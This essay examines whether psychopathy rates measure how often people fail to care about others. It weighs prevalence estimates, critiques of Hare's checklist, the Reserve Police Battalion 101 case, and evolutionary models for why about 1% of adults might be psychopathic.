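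Kiehl and Hoffman's number of supervised men is probably too high. It equals the 7,225,800 people of both sexes that Glaze (2010) counted under supervision at the end of 2009, in *Correctional Populations in the United States, 2009*, minus 7% for women. Women make up about 7% of prisoners but a much larger share of people on probation, and they were 18% of everyone under supervision in the Census Bureau's 2006 figures. The number of men was therefore closer to 5.9 million. The 1,075,000 also includes men in institutions, while the 1,150,000 it is divided by covers only men outside them.

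The figure is still high after correcting both errors. Suppose about 2 million of the 5.9 million men were in prison or jail. At 16%, 320,000 of them would be psychopaths, which brings the national total of male psychopaths to 1,470,000. If 16% of the 3.9 million men on probation and parole were psychopaths too, then 64% of all male psychopaths would be incarcerated, on probation or on parole.

Most of that 64% comes from applying a prison rate to people who are not in prison. In 2006, more than half of everyone under correctional supervision was on probation, which courts generally use for people they see no need to lock up. If 5% of the men on probation and parole were psychopaths, the 64% would fall to 35%. If their rate were 1%, like that of other men, it would fall to 24%.

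The strict community surveys are another reason to doubt the 16%. At that rate, 624,000 of the men on probation and parole would be psychopaths. But the surveys' average household rate of 0.27% would mean only about 310,000 psychopathic men in total outside institutions. Of the three surveys, only the one that found 0.9% is consistent with 624,000.

### Harm and frequency

If 1.2% of people outside prison are above the cut-off, such people would make up a little over 1% of all adults and nearly 16% of prisoners. That is good evidence that they do much more than their share of the harm that courts punish, though in England and Wales much of it was theft and other common crime. But courts had already selected the prisoners by their behaviour before any psychologist rated them, so the prison rate is not a second estimate of how often human beings fail to care. A town council would make the same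 mistake if it estimated the likely delay to its new swimming pool only from pools that had ended in lawsuits, because most of those would be late.

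## Does counting psychopaths count failures of caring?

The argument from psychopathy relies on the cut-off score to separate people who care about others from people who don't. But some people above the cut-off may care more than the label suggests, and some below it care very little. Others below it care a good deal and do terrible things anyway.

### How much of a score of 30 is about caring

The affective items carry only 8 of the 40 points on Hare's full checklist, so a man could reach 30 while scoring zero on all of them. Such a man probably doesn't exist, because people who lie, exploit and offend that much nearly always strike a rater as cold too. But a man with only moderate affective scores can easily reach 30, and a much colder man can fall well short. The table shows two invented ratings.

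| Facet | Most points | Chaotic repeat offender | Cold swindler, never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Interpersonal | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Lifestyle | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Antisocial | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Outside the facets | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 24 |

The repeat offender counts as a psychopath, but the swindler does not. Scaling up the swindler's total to make up for the item on revoked release, which cannot apply to him, brings it only to about 25. A person with no points in the antisocial facet needs nearly every other point on the list to reach 30. Of the roughly 3.5 billion ways to fill in the 20 items, more than 14 million add up to 30 or more, so two people with the same diagnosis can have rather little in common.

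Real scores are less scattered than that. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, rated 804 men in American prisons, of whom 178 scored 30 or more. These 178 averaged 12.1 out of 16 on Factor 1, which combines the interpersonal and affective items, so most of them did seem callous or manipulative to their raters. But the lowest Factor 1 score in the group was 8, which a man can reach by being charming, boastful, dishonest and manipulative, without scoring any points for coldness.

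The count can also miss men with affective deficits. In the same data, at least one of the 289 men who scored 20 or less in total had a Factor 1 score of 12, almost exactly the average for the psychopathic group. The interpersonal items can supply only 8 of those points, so he must have had at least 4 of the 8 affective points. His total was low because his life was not disorderly enough to raise it.

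Raters also find the affective items hard to score. They can check whether a man has broken parole, but they have to judge whether his regret is real. So the part of the total score most relevant to caring is both small and relatively unreliable.

### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

Some critics question the diagnosis itself. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science at the University of Toronto Mississauga, argues in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) that courts should stop using it. In 2018 he was still proposing ways to remove false positives, people wrongly labelled as psychopaths, from research samples, but by 2025 he had concluded that the evidence for the condition was poor. In an essay quoted in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026), he writes that diagnosed psychopaths' performance in empathy experiments is "entirely indistinguishable from normal controls".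 He says much the same about their supposedly shallow emotions when researchers measure skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity instead of relying on impressions.

His main support is a review he published with three colleagues in 2025, which Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises. They collected 66 studies, with 5,711 participants, that had tested empathy in people rated with one of Hare's checklists. Some studies used questionnaires and similar tools, while others asked participants to name the emotion in a face or voice. Only 182 of the 1,672 reported results (10.9%) were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than one time in twenty.

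A count of this kind can hide a real but weak effect. The studies averaged about 87 participants. If the true correlation between psychopathy and empathy were −0.1 (0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse link), a study of that size would reach significance only about 15% of the time. At −0.2, it would do so a little under half the time. A rate of 10.9% is therefore compatible with a weak link but hard to reconcile with a strong one.

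Larsen's team has a good answer to the objection that small samples were hiding a real effect. If they were, studies with more statistical power should have found the effect more often, but about 10.7% of the results were significant in the high-powered studies, compared with 18.6% in the low-powered ones. The team suspects that many of the positive results came from researchers trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. They did not average the results in a meta-analysis because more than a third of the studies had left out the necessary statistics.

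Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, averaged results across studies by limiting their analysis to one widely used empathy questionnaire and one questionnaire about people's awareness of their own emotions. Across 72 articles and 15,016 people, psychopathy had a correlation of −0.31 with empathy overall and −0.29 with empathic concern, the scale for sympathy towards people in trouble. These associations are real but modest. If both scores follow bell curves, about a quarter of people who score two standard deviations above average on psychopathy would report more concern for others than the average person.

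In studies that used Hare's checklists, however, the average correlation between Factor 1 and empathic concern was −0.02, practically zero, as Larsen would predict. That average comes from only six results, and its 95% confidence interval, −0.29 to 0.26, is too wide to rule out the average for all studies. Most of the other samples came from the general population, where researchers usually measure psychopathy by questionnaire. Some of those questionnaires ask directly about coldness. A scale called Meanness had a correlation of −0.62 with empathic concern, partly because people were answering similar questions twice.

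Radecki and colleagues' 804 prisoners are a better test, because trained staff rated every man's psychopathy from an interview and his files. On the empathy questionnaire, men rated 30 or more reported less concern for others than men rated 20 or less. The gap remained after adjusting for age, IQ, race, drug use and the men's reported ability to take another person's point of view. But the questionnaire still relies on self-report. A callous prisoner may claim to be kind, which would shrink the gap. Or he may describe himself as hard both in the interview and on the form, in which case the two measures would not be independent.

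Research on understanding other people gives Larsen less support, and "entirely indistinguishable" is too strong. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies and 7,463 people, found that people with more psychopathic traits did somewhat worse on tasks that require working out what others think or feel. The result was similar whether researchers measured the traits with a questionnaire or a clinical checklist.

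Popular accounts also exaggerate psychopaths' deficits in moral judgement. Larsen cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies and 4,376 people (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) against the belief that psychopaths profoundly lack moral values and cannot make moral judgements. This matters less for the question of caring than it may seem to, because Byrnes's sociopathic acquaintances also knew what was honourable but were not moved by it.

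Brain scans have not settled the matter either, as they have not shown that psychopaths lack some part of the brain that makes other people care. Larsen told The Marshall Project that more than a hundred imaging studies had produced no consistent pattern, and that head injuries, drug use and solitary confinement could explain some of the differences found in prisoners. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), a review Larsen co-wrote, reports mostly null results for a region at the front of the brain that many theories of psychopathy emphasise. Radecki and colleagues found that men with higher Factor 1 scores had a larger cortical surface in many regions, whereas most earlier work had reported less grey matter. They found no link between the structure of the cortex and the men's empathy scores.

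### What defenders of the diagnosis reply

Ava Green, a forensic psychologist at City St George's, University of London, accepts the review's numbers but argues in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* that laboratory tasks are too narrow to capture what goes wrong. Naming the emotion in a photograph requires no sacrifice and involves no one the participant knows. In ordinary life the other person may be a rival, a wife or a victim, and sympathy may stand in the way of something the psychopath wants. Someone can recognise distress without being troubled by it. Green would keep the concept of psychopathy, treat it as a matter of degree and measure it in several ways at once.

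There is some evidence that the choice of test matters. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with more psychopathic traits were no worse at recognising facial expressions but scored lower on a performance test of affective empathy (sharing another person's feeling). A review that combines both kinds of result will find many nulls even if psychopaths do lack sympathy. But if the usual tests cannot detect a lack of concern, then much of the evidence that psychopaths lack it comes from clinicians' impressions and from how psychopaths behave, which is what the lack of concern was supposed to explain.

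Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist in Seattle, told The Marshall Project that Larsen offers no convincing alternative explanation of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. Richards is right that this needs explaining, but the explanation need not be a lack of concern. Impulsiveness, addiction and a violent childhood could each account for part of it.

Abigail Marsh, who studies psychopathy, said in an interview with Persuasion that most people with psychopathy have some capacity for empathy and remorse, but that it is very suppressed. They feel these emotions mildly or rarely, and perhaps only about one or two people. That fits the evidence better than the view that they lack these emotions completely or the view that they are no different from other people.

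### Caring that is missing and caring that does not engage

If the capacity is there but weak or unused, it should be possible to bring it out. Meffert and colleagues (2013) tried to do so with psychopathic offenders in a brain scanner. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes the experiment's three parts. In one, each man simply watched clips of someone hurting another person's hand. In another, he had to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling. In the remaining part, he had his own hand hurt in the same way, so that the researchers could see which parts of his brain responded to his own pain.

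Watching someone in pain normally activates some of the same brain regions as being in pain. In one study, psychopathic offenders who merely watched showed no significant overlap, unlike the comparison group. When they were told to imagine the other person's feelings, their overlap was similar to the comparison group's, as was their response to their own pain. The researchers concluded that psychopaths can share another person's feeling but don't do it spontaneously.

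An overlap in brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone feels, and *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative. Burghart and Mier describe two further experiments with conflicting results. Arbuckle and Shane (2017) asked 22 parolees to increase their concern while looking at pictures of people in pain. Activity rose in regions associated with affective empathy, including in parolees with high checklist scores. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners who were told to imagine a painful event happening either to themselves or to someone else. Prisoners with psychopathy activated fewer regions than the others, but only when they imagined it happening to someone else, so in that study an instruction to think about the other person did not bring their activity up to normal.

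Tasks done outside a scanner give Meffert's reading some support. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task tells them to take someone else's perspective, and considerably worse when nothing prompts them to. One proposed explanation is that a psychopath concentrates so narrowly on what he wants that he fails to process anything else, including the fear of the person in front of him. If so, he could feel sympathy but seldom would, because it is seldom relevant to his goal.

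For decades many clinicians believed that nothing could change psychopaths, as one would expect if the capacity to care were missing. A 1992 study did much to support this belief. It found that psychopathic patients from a Canadian institution reoffended sooner and more violently than a comparison group. But Larsen told The Marshall Project that the staff there had shut patients in a closet for days, stripped them naked and given them hallucinogens. Later reviews mostly conclude that psychopaths benefit from rehabilitation about as much as other offenders do. However, benefit in those studies usually means less crime, and a person can commit fewer crimes without coming to care about anyone.

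If Meffert's interpretation is right, whether a psychopath counts as a failure of caring depends on what caring is supposed to do. His victims needed him to feel for them without being instructed to, and by that standard he is a failure. But he can feel for others when instructed to, so he has some capacity for sympathy. Byrnes conjectured that Sympathy Reward is very weak or absent in sociopaths. The experiments fit a weak drive, or one that the sight of suffering doesn't reliably trigger, better than an absent one. So the 1% figure is probably too high as an estimate of how many people lack the capacity entirely, even if the surveys behind it are accurate.

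### People below the line

Counting psychopaths also misses some callous people. Since psychopathy is a matter of degree, there must be many people just under the cutoff who care little about others. Others, like the swindler in the table, never meet a rater. Green adds that women with these traits may show them more through manipulation and emotional detachment than through open aggression, and a checklist developed with male prisoners is likely to miss those signs.

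Serious violence doesn't require a high score either. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 262 young men averaged 3.2 out of 8 on the affective items, and only about 4% reached the cut-off of 30. Larsen mentions a study in which many serial killers did not score especially high.

All of these people broke the rules of their society, but the greatest harms have usually needed the cooperation of people who followed them. The historian Christopher Browning studied one such group, Reserve Police Battalion 101, in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Its roughly 500 men came from Hamburg and were mostly middle-aged and working-class. They were too old for the German army, and nobody had picked them for their brutality. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had orders to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland.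 The men were to set aside those fit for forced labour and shoot everyone else, including the women and children.

Trapp was visibly distressed. Before the killing began he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out during the day by asking for different duties or keeping out of sight. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads refused or evaded the task. At least 80% went on shooting until the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. By the end of 1943 it had shot at least 38,000 Jews and helped send about 45,000 more to the death camp at Treblinka.

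Psychopathy cannot explain much of this. If 100 men were assigned to shoot and 80 carried on, a psychopathy rate of 1% would mean that at least 79 of the 80 were not psychopaths. Even if psychopaths were as common in the battalion as among North American prisoners, at about 16%, and every one of them kept shooting, the other 64 killers would still be below the cut-off for psychopathy.

Most of the men also still had some capacity for sympathy. Browning writes that they returned to their barracks that evening shaken and angry, drank heavily and did not want to talk about the massacre. They found later massacres easier. His evidence comes mainly from West German prosecutors' interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s. Some may have falsely claimed that they refused to shoot, so the true share of refusers could be lower than he estimates.

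Browning put most weight on conformity. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked looking weak, and many found that harder than killing strangers. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), thought the men killed willingly because German culture had taught them a violent hatred of Jews. Neither explanation requires the killers to be psychopaths, and the same men could go home on leave and be kind to their children. On Browning's account, their concern for the victims gave way to the opinion of the group and the authority behind the order, while on Goldhagen's it did not extend to Jews at all.

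The 80% figure from a single battalion during a genocide would be as misleading a base rate for people in general as the rate of psychopathy among prisoners. How often this kind of failure happens depends on what people's leaders, comrades and enemies are doing, so there is no fixed rate for a survey to find.

Hare's checklist measures a more lasting pattern. A rater judges whether a person has been cold, deceitful and irresponsible with nearly everyone, in many settings, throughout his life. The 1% figure is a rough estimate of how many people have that broad, lifelong lack of concern. It includes some people whose main trouble is impulsiveness and crime, and leaves out some cold people with orderly lives. It doesn't measure how many people really care about others, but only within their own group, or set their concern aside when an authority or their friends expect them to. If psychologists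 could have rated the men of Battalion 101 in Hamburg before the war, they might have found about five psychopaths, but they could not have predicted from the scores what most of the other 495 would do in Poland.

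## Did natural selection fail, or does it keep psychopathy in the population?

If the higher estimates are right, one adult in a hundred has a broad, lifelong lack of concern for others. That is a failure rate only if natural selection worked against such people and could not eliminate them. But selection may have had little effect on psychopathy, if psychopaths left about as many descendants as everyone else, or it may have favoured psychopaths while they were rare. Researchers have argued for each of these three possibilities, and any of them could produce a rate of 1%.

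### Mutations that arrive as fast as selection removes them

Every child carries several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Most have no effect, but occasionally one damages a gene. If the damage causes a disorder that leaves people with fewer children, selection makes the damaged copies rarer while new mutations add more. The frequency of damaged copies settles where the two processes cancel out, a state geneticists call mutation-selection balance.

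A short calculation gives that frequency. The mutation rate, u, is the chance per generation that a new mutation damages a given copy of the gene. The fitness cost, s, is the proportion by which the disorder reduces a person's number of children. Each person has two copies of the gene, so in a population of N people, mutation damages about 2Nu copies in each generation.

A recessive disorder affects only people with two damaged copies of a gene. If a share q of all copies are damaged, and people choose partners without regard to the gene, a share q² of people have two. Those Nq² people carry 2Nq² damaged copies, and because they have fewer children, a fraction s of these copies, or 2Nq²s, is lost. At equilibrium this loss equals the 2Nu copies that mutation adds, so the incidence of the disorder, q², is u/s.

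A dominant disorder affects anyone with a single damaged copy of the gene. When such copies are rare, about 2Nq people have one, and selection removes about 2Nqs copies per generation. At equilibrium, this equals the 2Nu copies that mutation adds, so q = u/s. The share of people affected is about 2q, or 2u/s.

With a mutation rate of u = 0.00001 per gene and a selection coefficient of s = 0.1, a recessive disorder affects 1 person in 10,000 and a dominant one affects 2 in 10,000. To affect 1% of people, psychopathy would need about 100 recessive genes or 50 dominant ones, each able to cause it alone.

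Inherited deafness works roughly like this. Geneticists have found more than 100 genes in which damage can cause deafness, and many of these forms of deafness are recessive. Together, these genes account for at most about 1 deaf child in 1,000 births, or roughly 1 in 100,000 per gene. If damage to the genes behind caring caused psychopathy at the same rate per gene, a 1% rate of psychopathy would require about 1,000 such genes.

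Psychopathy is more likely to arise from many variants of small effect than from many single-gene disorders. Keller and Miller (2006), in *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, asked why selection can build complex organs but has not removed the genes behind disorders such as schizophrenia. They argued that thousands of genes affect human behaviour, so mutations can do slight damage in very many places. Everyone carries some of these mutations, and people who carry an unusually harmful set become ill.

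In that case each variant behind psychopathy has very little effect on how many children its carriers have. Suppose a variant raises a carrier's risk of psychopathy from 1% to 1.1%, and psychopaths have 10% fewer children. On average, carriers then have one fewer child in every 10,000. At that rate selection takes about 7,000 generations, close to 200,000 years, to halve the variant's frequency, and new variants keep arising. So selection could have worked against psychopathy for as long as our species has existed without removing it.

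The variants need not be harmful. Jerome Wakefield, whose definition of mental disorder most people in this debate use, suggested in *High mental disorder rates are based on invalid measures* (2006) that some true disorders come from unlucky combinations of normal variants. Two parents of ordinary warmth could have a very cold child, much as two parents of ordinary height occasionally have a very short one.

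### An advantage that shrinks as exploiters multiply

Linda Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, proposed that selection keeps sociopaths in the population at a low level. A person who lies, cheats and abandons partners can do well among trusting people. As such people become more common, others grow wary and cheats meet one another more often, so cheating becomes less successful. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's advantage depends on how common the trait is. Evolutionary writers call such a trait a strategy, even though it doesn't have to be planned.

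In a toy model, let p be the share of exploiters in the population, and suppose their advantage over everyone else in number of children is a − dp. Here a is their advantage when they are so rare that nobody is on guard, and d is how steeply it falls as they spread. They stop spreading when a − dp = 0, so their share settles at p = a/d. With a = 0.01 and d = 1, that is 1%.

| Share of exploiters | Their advantage in children | What happens next |
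|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.9% | They become more common |
| 0.5% | +0.5% | They become more common |
| 1% | 0 | Their share stays the same |
| 2% | −1% | They become rarer |
| 5% | −4% | They become rarer |

With these numbers, selection would return the share to 1% only slowly. If a war or a migration raised it to 2%, selection would need about 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, to bring it down to 1.5%. City life has changed how easily cheats can find strangers and how easily victims can warn one another, so even if Mealey was right, today's rate may be some way from the equilibrium.

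Selection probably maintains rare types in some animals. In the ruff, a wading bird, most males fight for a patch of ground where they display to females. Fewer than one male in a hundred is a "faeder", which looks like a female and mates while the other males are busy. The difference comes from a block of genes that birds inherit as a unit.

Mutation and frequency-dependent selection can both produce a 1% rate of psychopathy, so the rate alone cannot show which is responsible. In the toy model of frequency-dependent selection, only the ratio of a to d matters, so a = 0.05 with d = 5 also gives 1%. Mutation gives 1% with 100 recessive genes and a fitness loss of 0.1, or with 500 and a loss of 0.5. Nobody has measured a, d or the number of genes, and with other values either model would fit a rate of 0.1% or 4.5% equally well. The models differ on reproduction, since psychopaths must have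 fewer surviving children than other people if harmful mutations are the cause, but about as many if they are exploiters at equilibrium.

Mealey's theory has a genetic problem that the ruff avoids. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) pointed out in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If charm, fearlessness and lack of remorse depended on separate genes, children would often inherit some of these traits without the others, and a strategy that needs all three would be lost. Selection can keep a complex strategy intact if everyone has the genes for it and a simple switch turns it on.

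Mealey thought the genetic predisposition to sociopathy followed a bell curve, with no single gene separating sociopaths from everyone else, and that selection kept a small, fixed percentage of people at the extreme. This fits the finding that psychopathy is a matter of degree, but it makes her theory harder to distinguish from the theory of many small mutations. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called her evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and said she had read too much into the genetic evidence. In a 2004 commentary, *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis*, he argued that at least one other hypothesis explained her data equally well.

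### A response to a harsh childhood, or a trait that costs little

Psychopathy might also be something that many people could develop in response to their childhood environment. On this view, a child in a violent or unpredictable household gains little from trust, and a weaker bodily reaction to threat or disapproval protects the child from constant stress. Callousness would then be a response that people in general evolved the capacity for, and its frequency would vary with the conditions in which children grow up.

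A Serbian study of male convicts fits this idea. Međedović and colleagues (2017) found that men with strong affective traits of psychopathy had more children if their parents had abused drugs or alcohol. But Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, see little evidence for a form of psychopathy that depends on circumstances. They point out that a bad family environment generally predicts serious misconduct in young people, but those with strong callous-unemotional traits misbehave whatever their family is like.

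Psychopathy may also have little overall effect on reproduction. Studies link psychopathic traits to having sex earlier and with more partners, which may lead to more children. The same traits are linked to child neglect and poorer health, which may reduce the number of children who survive. If these effects roughly cancel out, selection neither favors nor removes the trait, and chance determines how common it is.

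Keller and Miller doubted that explanation for mental disorders in general, because the cancelling has to be very exact. In a population with 10,000 breeding adults, a common estimate for our distant ancestors, a gene variant behaves as if it were neutral only if it changes its carriers' number of children by less than about 1 in 20,000. But a variant that raises the risk of psychopathy by a tenth of a percentage point can meet that condition even if psychopaths have noticeably fewer children. If they have 5% fewer, the variant reduces its carriers' number of children by 1 in 20,000, which is right around the limit.

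The table shows what each explanation implies about the 1%.

| Explanation | Psychopaths' number of children | Is 1% an error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mutations | Lower than other people's | Yes |
| Unlucky combinations of normal variants | Probably lower | Yes, though no gene is damaged |
| Exploiters kept rare by their own success | About the same | No |
| Response to harsh conditions | Higher than it would be without the response | No, and the rate should vary with conditions |
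| Near-neutral trait | About the same | No, because selection never worked against it |

Glenn, Kurzban and Raine (2011), in *Evolutionary Theory and Psychopathy*, weighed two models of psychopathy as an adaptive strategy against one in which it results from accumulated mutations. They found the evidence too weak to choose firmly among them. Later studies have added useful tests, but most compare adaptation with disorder and leave out the possibility that psychopathy has little net effect on reproductive success.

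### How many children psychopaths have

The most direct test is to compare how many children people have. According to Pullman and colleagues, people with higher psychopathy scores have more children, both among offenders and in the community, whereas people with serious mental disorders tend to have fewer. Other studies find no advantage, a disadvantage, or an advantage only for the interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation. People who score higher on the antisocial traits tend to die earlier, and so do their children. The studies also differ in whether they include women and people who are still young enough to have more children.

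Studies usually include too few psychopaths to settle whether psychopaths have fewer children than other people. If people have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, a study needs about 770 psychopaths and 770 other people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% shortfall. The British household survey found about four people who met even the lower cut-off for psychopathy.

Criminal records provide much larger samples than studies of psychopathy, but they measure something else. *Criminal offending as part of an alternative reproductive strategy* (Yao, Långström and colleagues, 2014) used registers of the whole Swedish population and found that people with a criminal conviction had more children than people without one, because they had children with several partners. Most convicted people are not psychopaths, but the result makes it less likely that an antisocial way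 of life greatly reduces the number of children a person has in a modern country.

Sweden is a poor guide to the conditions in which humans evolved. Schools, doctors and welfare payments give an abandoned child there a good chance of growing up. Among hunter-gatherers, if a father contributes nothing, his children may die and other people may stop sharing food with him. The mutation theory requires that psychopathy reduced reproductive success in the past, and counting children today cannot rule that out.

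### Violence towards relatives

Relatives share many of a person's genes, so selection disfavors harming them. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* (Krupp, Sewall and colleagues, 2012) used this to test whether psychopathy is a disorder. It followed Wakefield in defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, in which a mental mechanism fails to do what selection shaped it to do and the failure harms someone. People with serious mental illness are more likely than others to attack their own families. Psychopaths should do the same if psychopathy is a similar breakdown, but they should mostly spare their relatives if it is a strategy for exploiting others.

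The researchers reviewed 400 files on violent men assessed at a mental health centre in Penetanguishene, Ontario, and could use 289. Raters scored each man on the full checklist from his file, and 109 reached 25, the cut-off for scoring from files alone. The researchers also recorded whether the victim of the offence that brought him to the centre was a close relative (32 cases), a more distant relative (9) or unrelated (248). They counted spouses and stepchildren as unrelated.

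Men with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to have attacked a relative (p < 0.001). They also committed more sexual assaults, which people rarely commit against blood relatives, but the pattern held without the 53 sexual cases. Living arrangements mattered more, because psychopathic offenders were less likely to have been living with relatives and so had fewer chances to hurt them. Without the 49 men who had lived with relatives, the link was much weaker and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065).

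The result is reasonable evidence that violent psychopaths don't attack their families indiscriminately. It is weaker evidence that they hold back because of kinship, since part of the pattern comes from whom they lived with. The psychopaths were also compared only with other violent offenders. All 289 men were under assessment at a mental health centre, and some had schizophrenia. If mentally ill men committed many of the attacks on relatives, psychopaths would look restrained next to them even if they were no more careful of their families than ordinary people are.

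In *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?*, Leedom and Hartoonian Almas (2012) disputed the inference that psychopathy is an adaptation because psychopathic people spare their relatives from violence. They argued that most psychopathic people are not violent, so violence is a poor measure of the harm they do to their families. Krupp and colleagues replied in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013) that even rare violence matters to selection because its effects are so large. But they again conceded that the cumulative harm to a psychopath's relatives, including damage to the family's reputation, may be substantial. A man who never hits his sister but drains her savings and neglects his children still reduces his relatives' chances of surviving and reproducing, and no good study has measured this kind of harm.

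### Handedness and disturbed development

Harmful mutations and problems before or around birth can disturb brain development. Left-handedness and mixed-handedness are slightly more common in people who had a difficult birth or low birth weight and in people with schizophrenia, so researchers sometimes use them as a crude sign of such disturbance. Pullman and colleagues collected 16 comparisons, with 1,818 participants in all, to test whether psychopaths are less often right-handed than other people.

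They expressed the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A positive d means that the more psychopathic group had more people who were not right-handed. For comparison, the result of an earlier meta-analysis of schizophrenia corresponds to a d of 0.24.

| Groups compared | People | Difference (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community adults with high and low psychopathy | 757 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
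| Psychopathic and other offenders | 966 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| Psychopathic and other psychiatric patients | 95 | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but two of the three intervals include the value for schizophrenia. The third, for the comparison between offenders, narrowly excludes it. The community figure was 0.14 until the researchers reduced the weight of one large study. The result for offenders fits poorly with the theory that psychopathy is a strategy, because Pullman and colleagues had expected psychopathic offenders to show fewer signs of disturbance than other offenders, many of whom have had damaging early lives.

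They do report one result supporting the strategy theory, that offenders with higher Factor 1 scores tended to be more right-handed (d = −0.27). But the result depends on excluding as an outlier a study that supplied 420 of the 626 people. With that study included, the difference is small and in the opposite direction (d = 0.10).

Handedness may not be sensitive enough to tell the two theories apart. *Handedness in schizophrenia and affective disorders* (2024) compared 1,213 psychiatric patients with 994 healthy people. Left-handers made up 5.4% of the patients and 4.7% of the healthy group, and mixed-handed people made up 15.7% and 12%. The overall difference was d = 0.10, about the same as the difference between psychopathic and other offenders. If handedness barely differs between people with recognised disorders and healthy people, finding no difference in psychopaths is weak evidence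 on whether they have a disorder.

Other signs of disturbed development are consistent with the handedness results. A 2001 study by Lalumière and colleagues found that offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer complications around birth and more symmetrical bodies. These results are evidence against the idea that psychopathy usually comes from damage early in life. They are weaker evidence against mutations of small effect as a cause, because such mutations could weaken sympathy without disturbing anything as general as symmetry or handedness.

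### What the genome shows so far

Twin studies attribute roughly half of the differences in psychopathic traits to genes, and genetic surveys can show what kind of genes these are. In *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (2022), Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues searched the genomes of 85,359 people for common variants associated with antisocial behaviour. They found one region, in the gene FOXP2, and its effect was very small. If a single genetic switch, like the one that makes a ruff a faeder, were common enough and had much influence on antisocial behaviour, the search should have found it. The result is more consistent with many variants of small effect, as both the mutation theory and the near-neutral theory predict.

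In an earlier paper, *Exploring the genetic correlations of antisocial behaviour and life history traits*, the same group (Tielbeek, Barnes and colleagues, 2018) estimated a genetic correlation of 0.50 between antisocial behaviour and number of children. A genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the same variants influence two traits. Variants associated with antisocial behaviour therefore also tend to be associated with having more children, and with having the first one younger. This is hard to reconcile with selection against these variants today, although the pattern may have been different in the past.

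Both studies measured antisocial behaviour broadly, mostly with questionnaires, and the genes behind coldness may differ from those behind fighting and theft.

### Reports from small societies

If selection maintains a small percentage of exploiters, they should turn up in every kind of society. In *Psychiatric Labeling in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (1976), the anthropologist Jane Murphy describes two non-Western terms that seem close in meaning to "psychopath". Yupik speakers on an island in the Bering Sea used the word *kunlangeta* for someone who knows what to do but does not do it. Their example was a man who repeatedly lies, cheats and steals, stays behind when the others go hunting and takes advantage of the women, and ignores every reprimand. The Yoruba of Nigeria had a similar word, *arankan*, for a malicious and uncooperative person who always goes his own way. Neither group thought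 its healers could change such people.

Murphy's reports make it unlikely that big cities or modern institutions created psychopathy. They do not give a rate, and having a word for the type shows only that people had met or heard of it. Such a man might also have risked being killed. When Murphy asked her Yupik informants what would have happened to a *kunlangeta* in earlier times, one man said that somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody was looking.

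A cheat's reputation spreads fast in a community where everyone knows everyone. Hunter-gatherer camps often hold only 30 to 40 people, who depend on one another for food and can shun a person who does not share. In the toy model this would mean a small a or a large d, and so an equilibrium well below 1%. A man could escape his reputation by moving to another camp, but nobody knows how often exploiters managed that. The case for Mealey's theory depends heavily on how much advantage cheats had in societies like these, and there is very little evidence about that.

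The tests give no good reason to think that psychopaths have markedly fewer children today, and the genetic studies show no sign of a special exploiting type. The simplest explanation is therefore many genetic variants of small effect that reduce reproduction slightly or not at all. If they reduced it slightly, most of the 1% is error. If they didn't reduce it, selection was never removing psychopaths, so their survival isn't evidence of what selection can do.

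### Hearts, hearing and schizophrenia

A failure rate of 1% is not unusual, even for something that selection worked on for so long. Nearly 1% of babies are born with a heart defect, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Other conditions of similar frequency suggest that some rate of failure is normal for a complex function.

| Condition | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|
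| Heart defects present at birth | 8 to 10 per 1,000 babies |
| Heart defects serious enough to need early treatment | 2 to 3 per 1,000 babies |
| Permanent hearing loss present at birth | 1 to 3 per 1,000 babies |
| Schizophrenia at some point in life | 4 to 7 per 1,000 people |
| Psychopathy at the strict cut-off, in household surveys | 1 to 9 per 1,000 adults |

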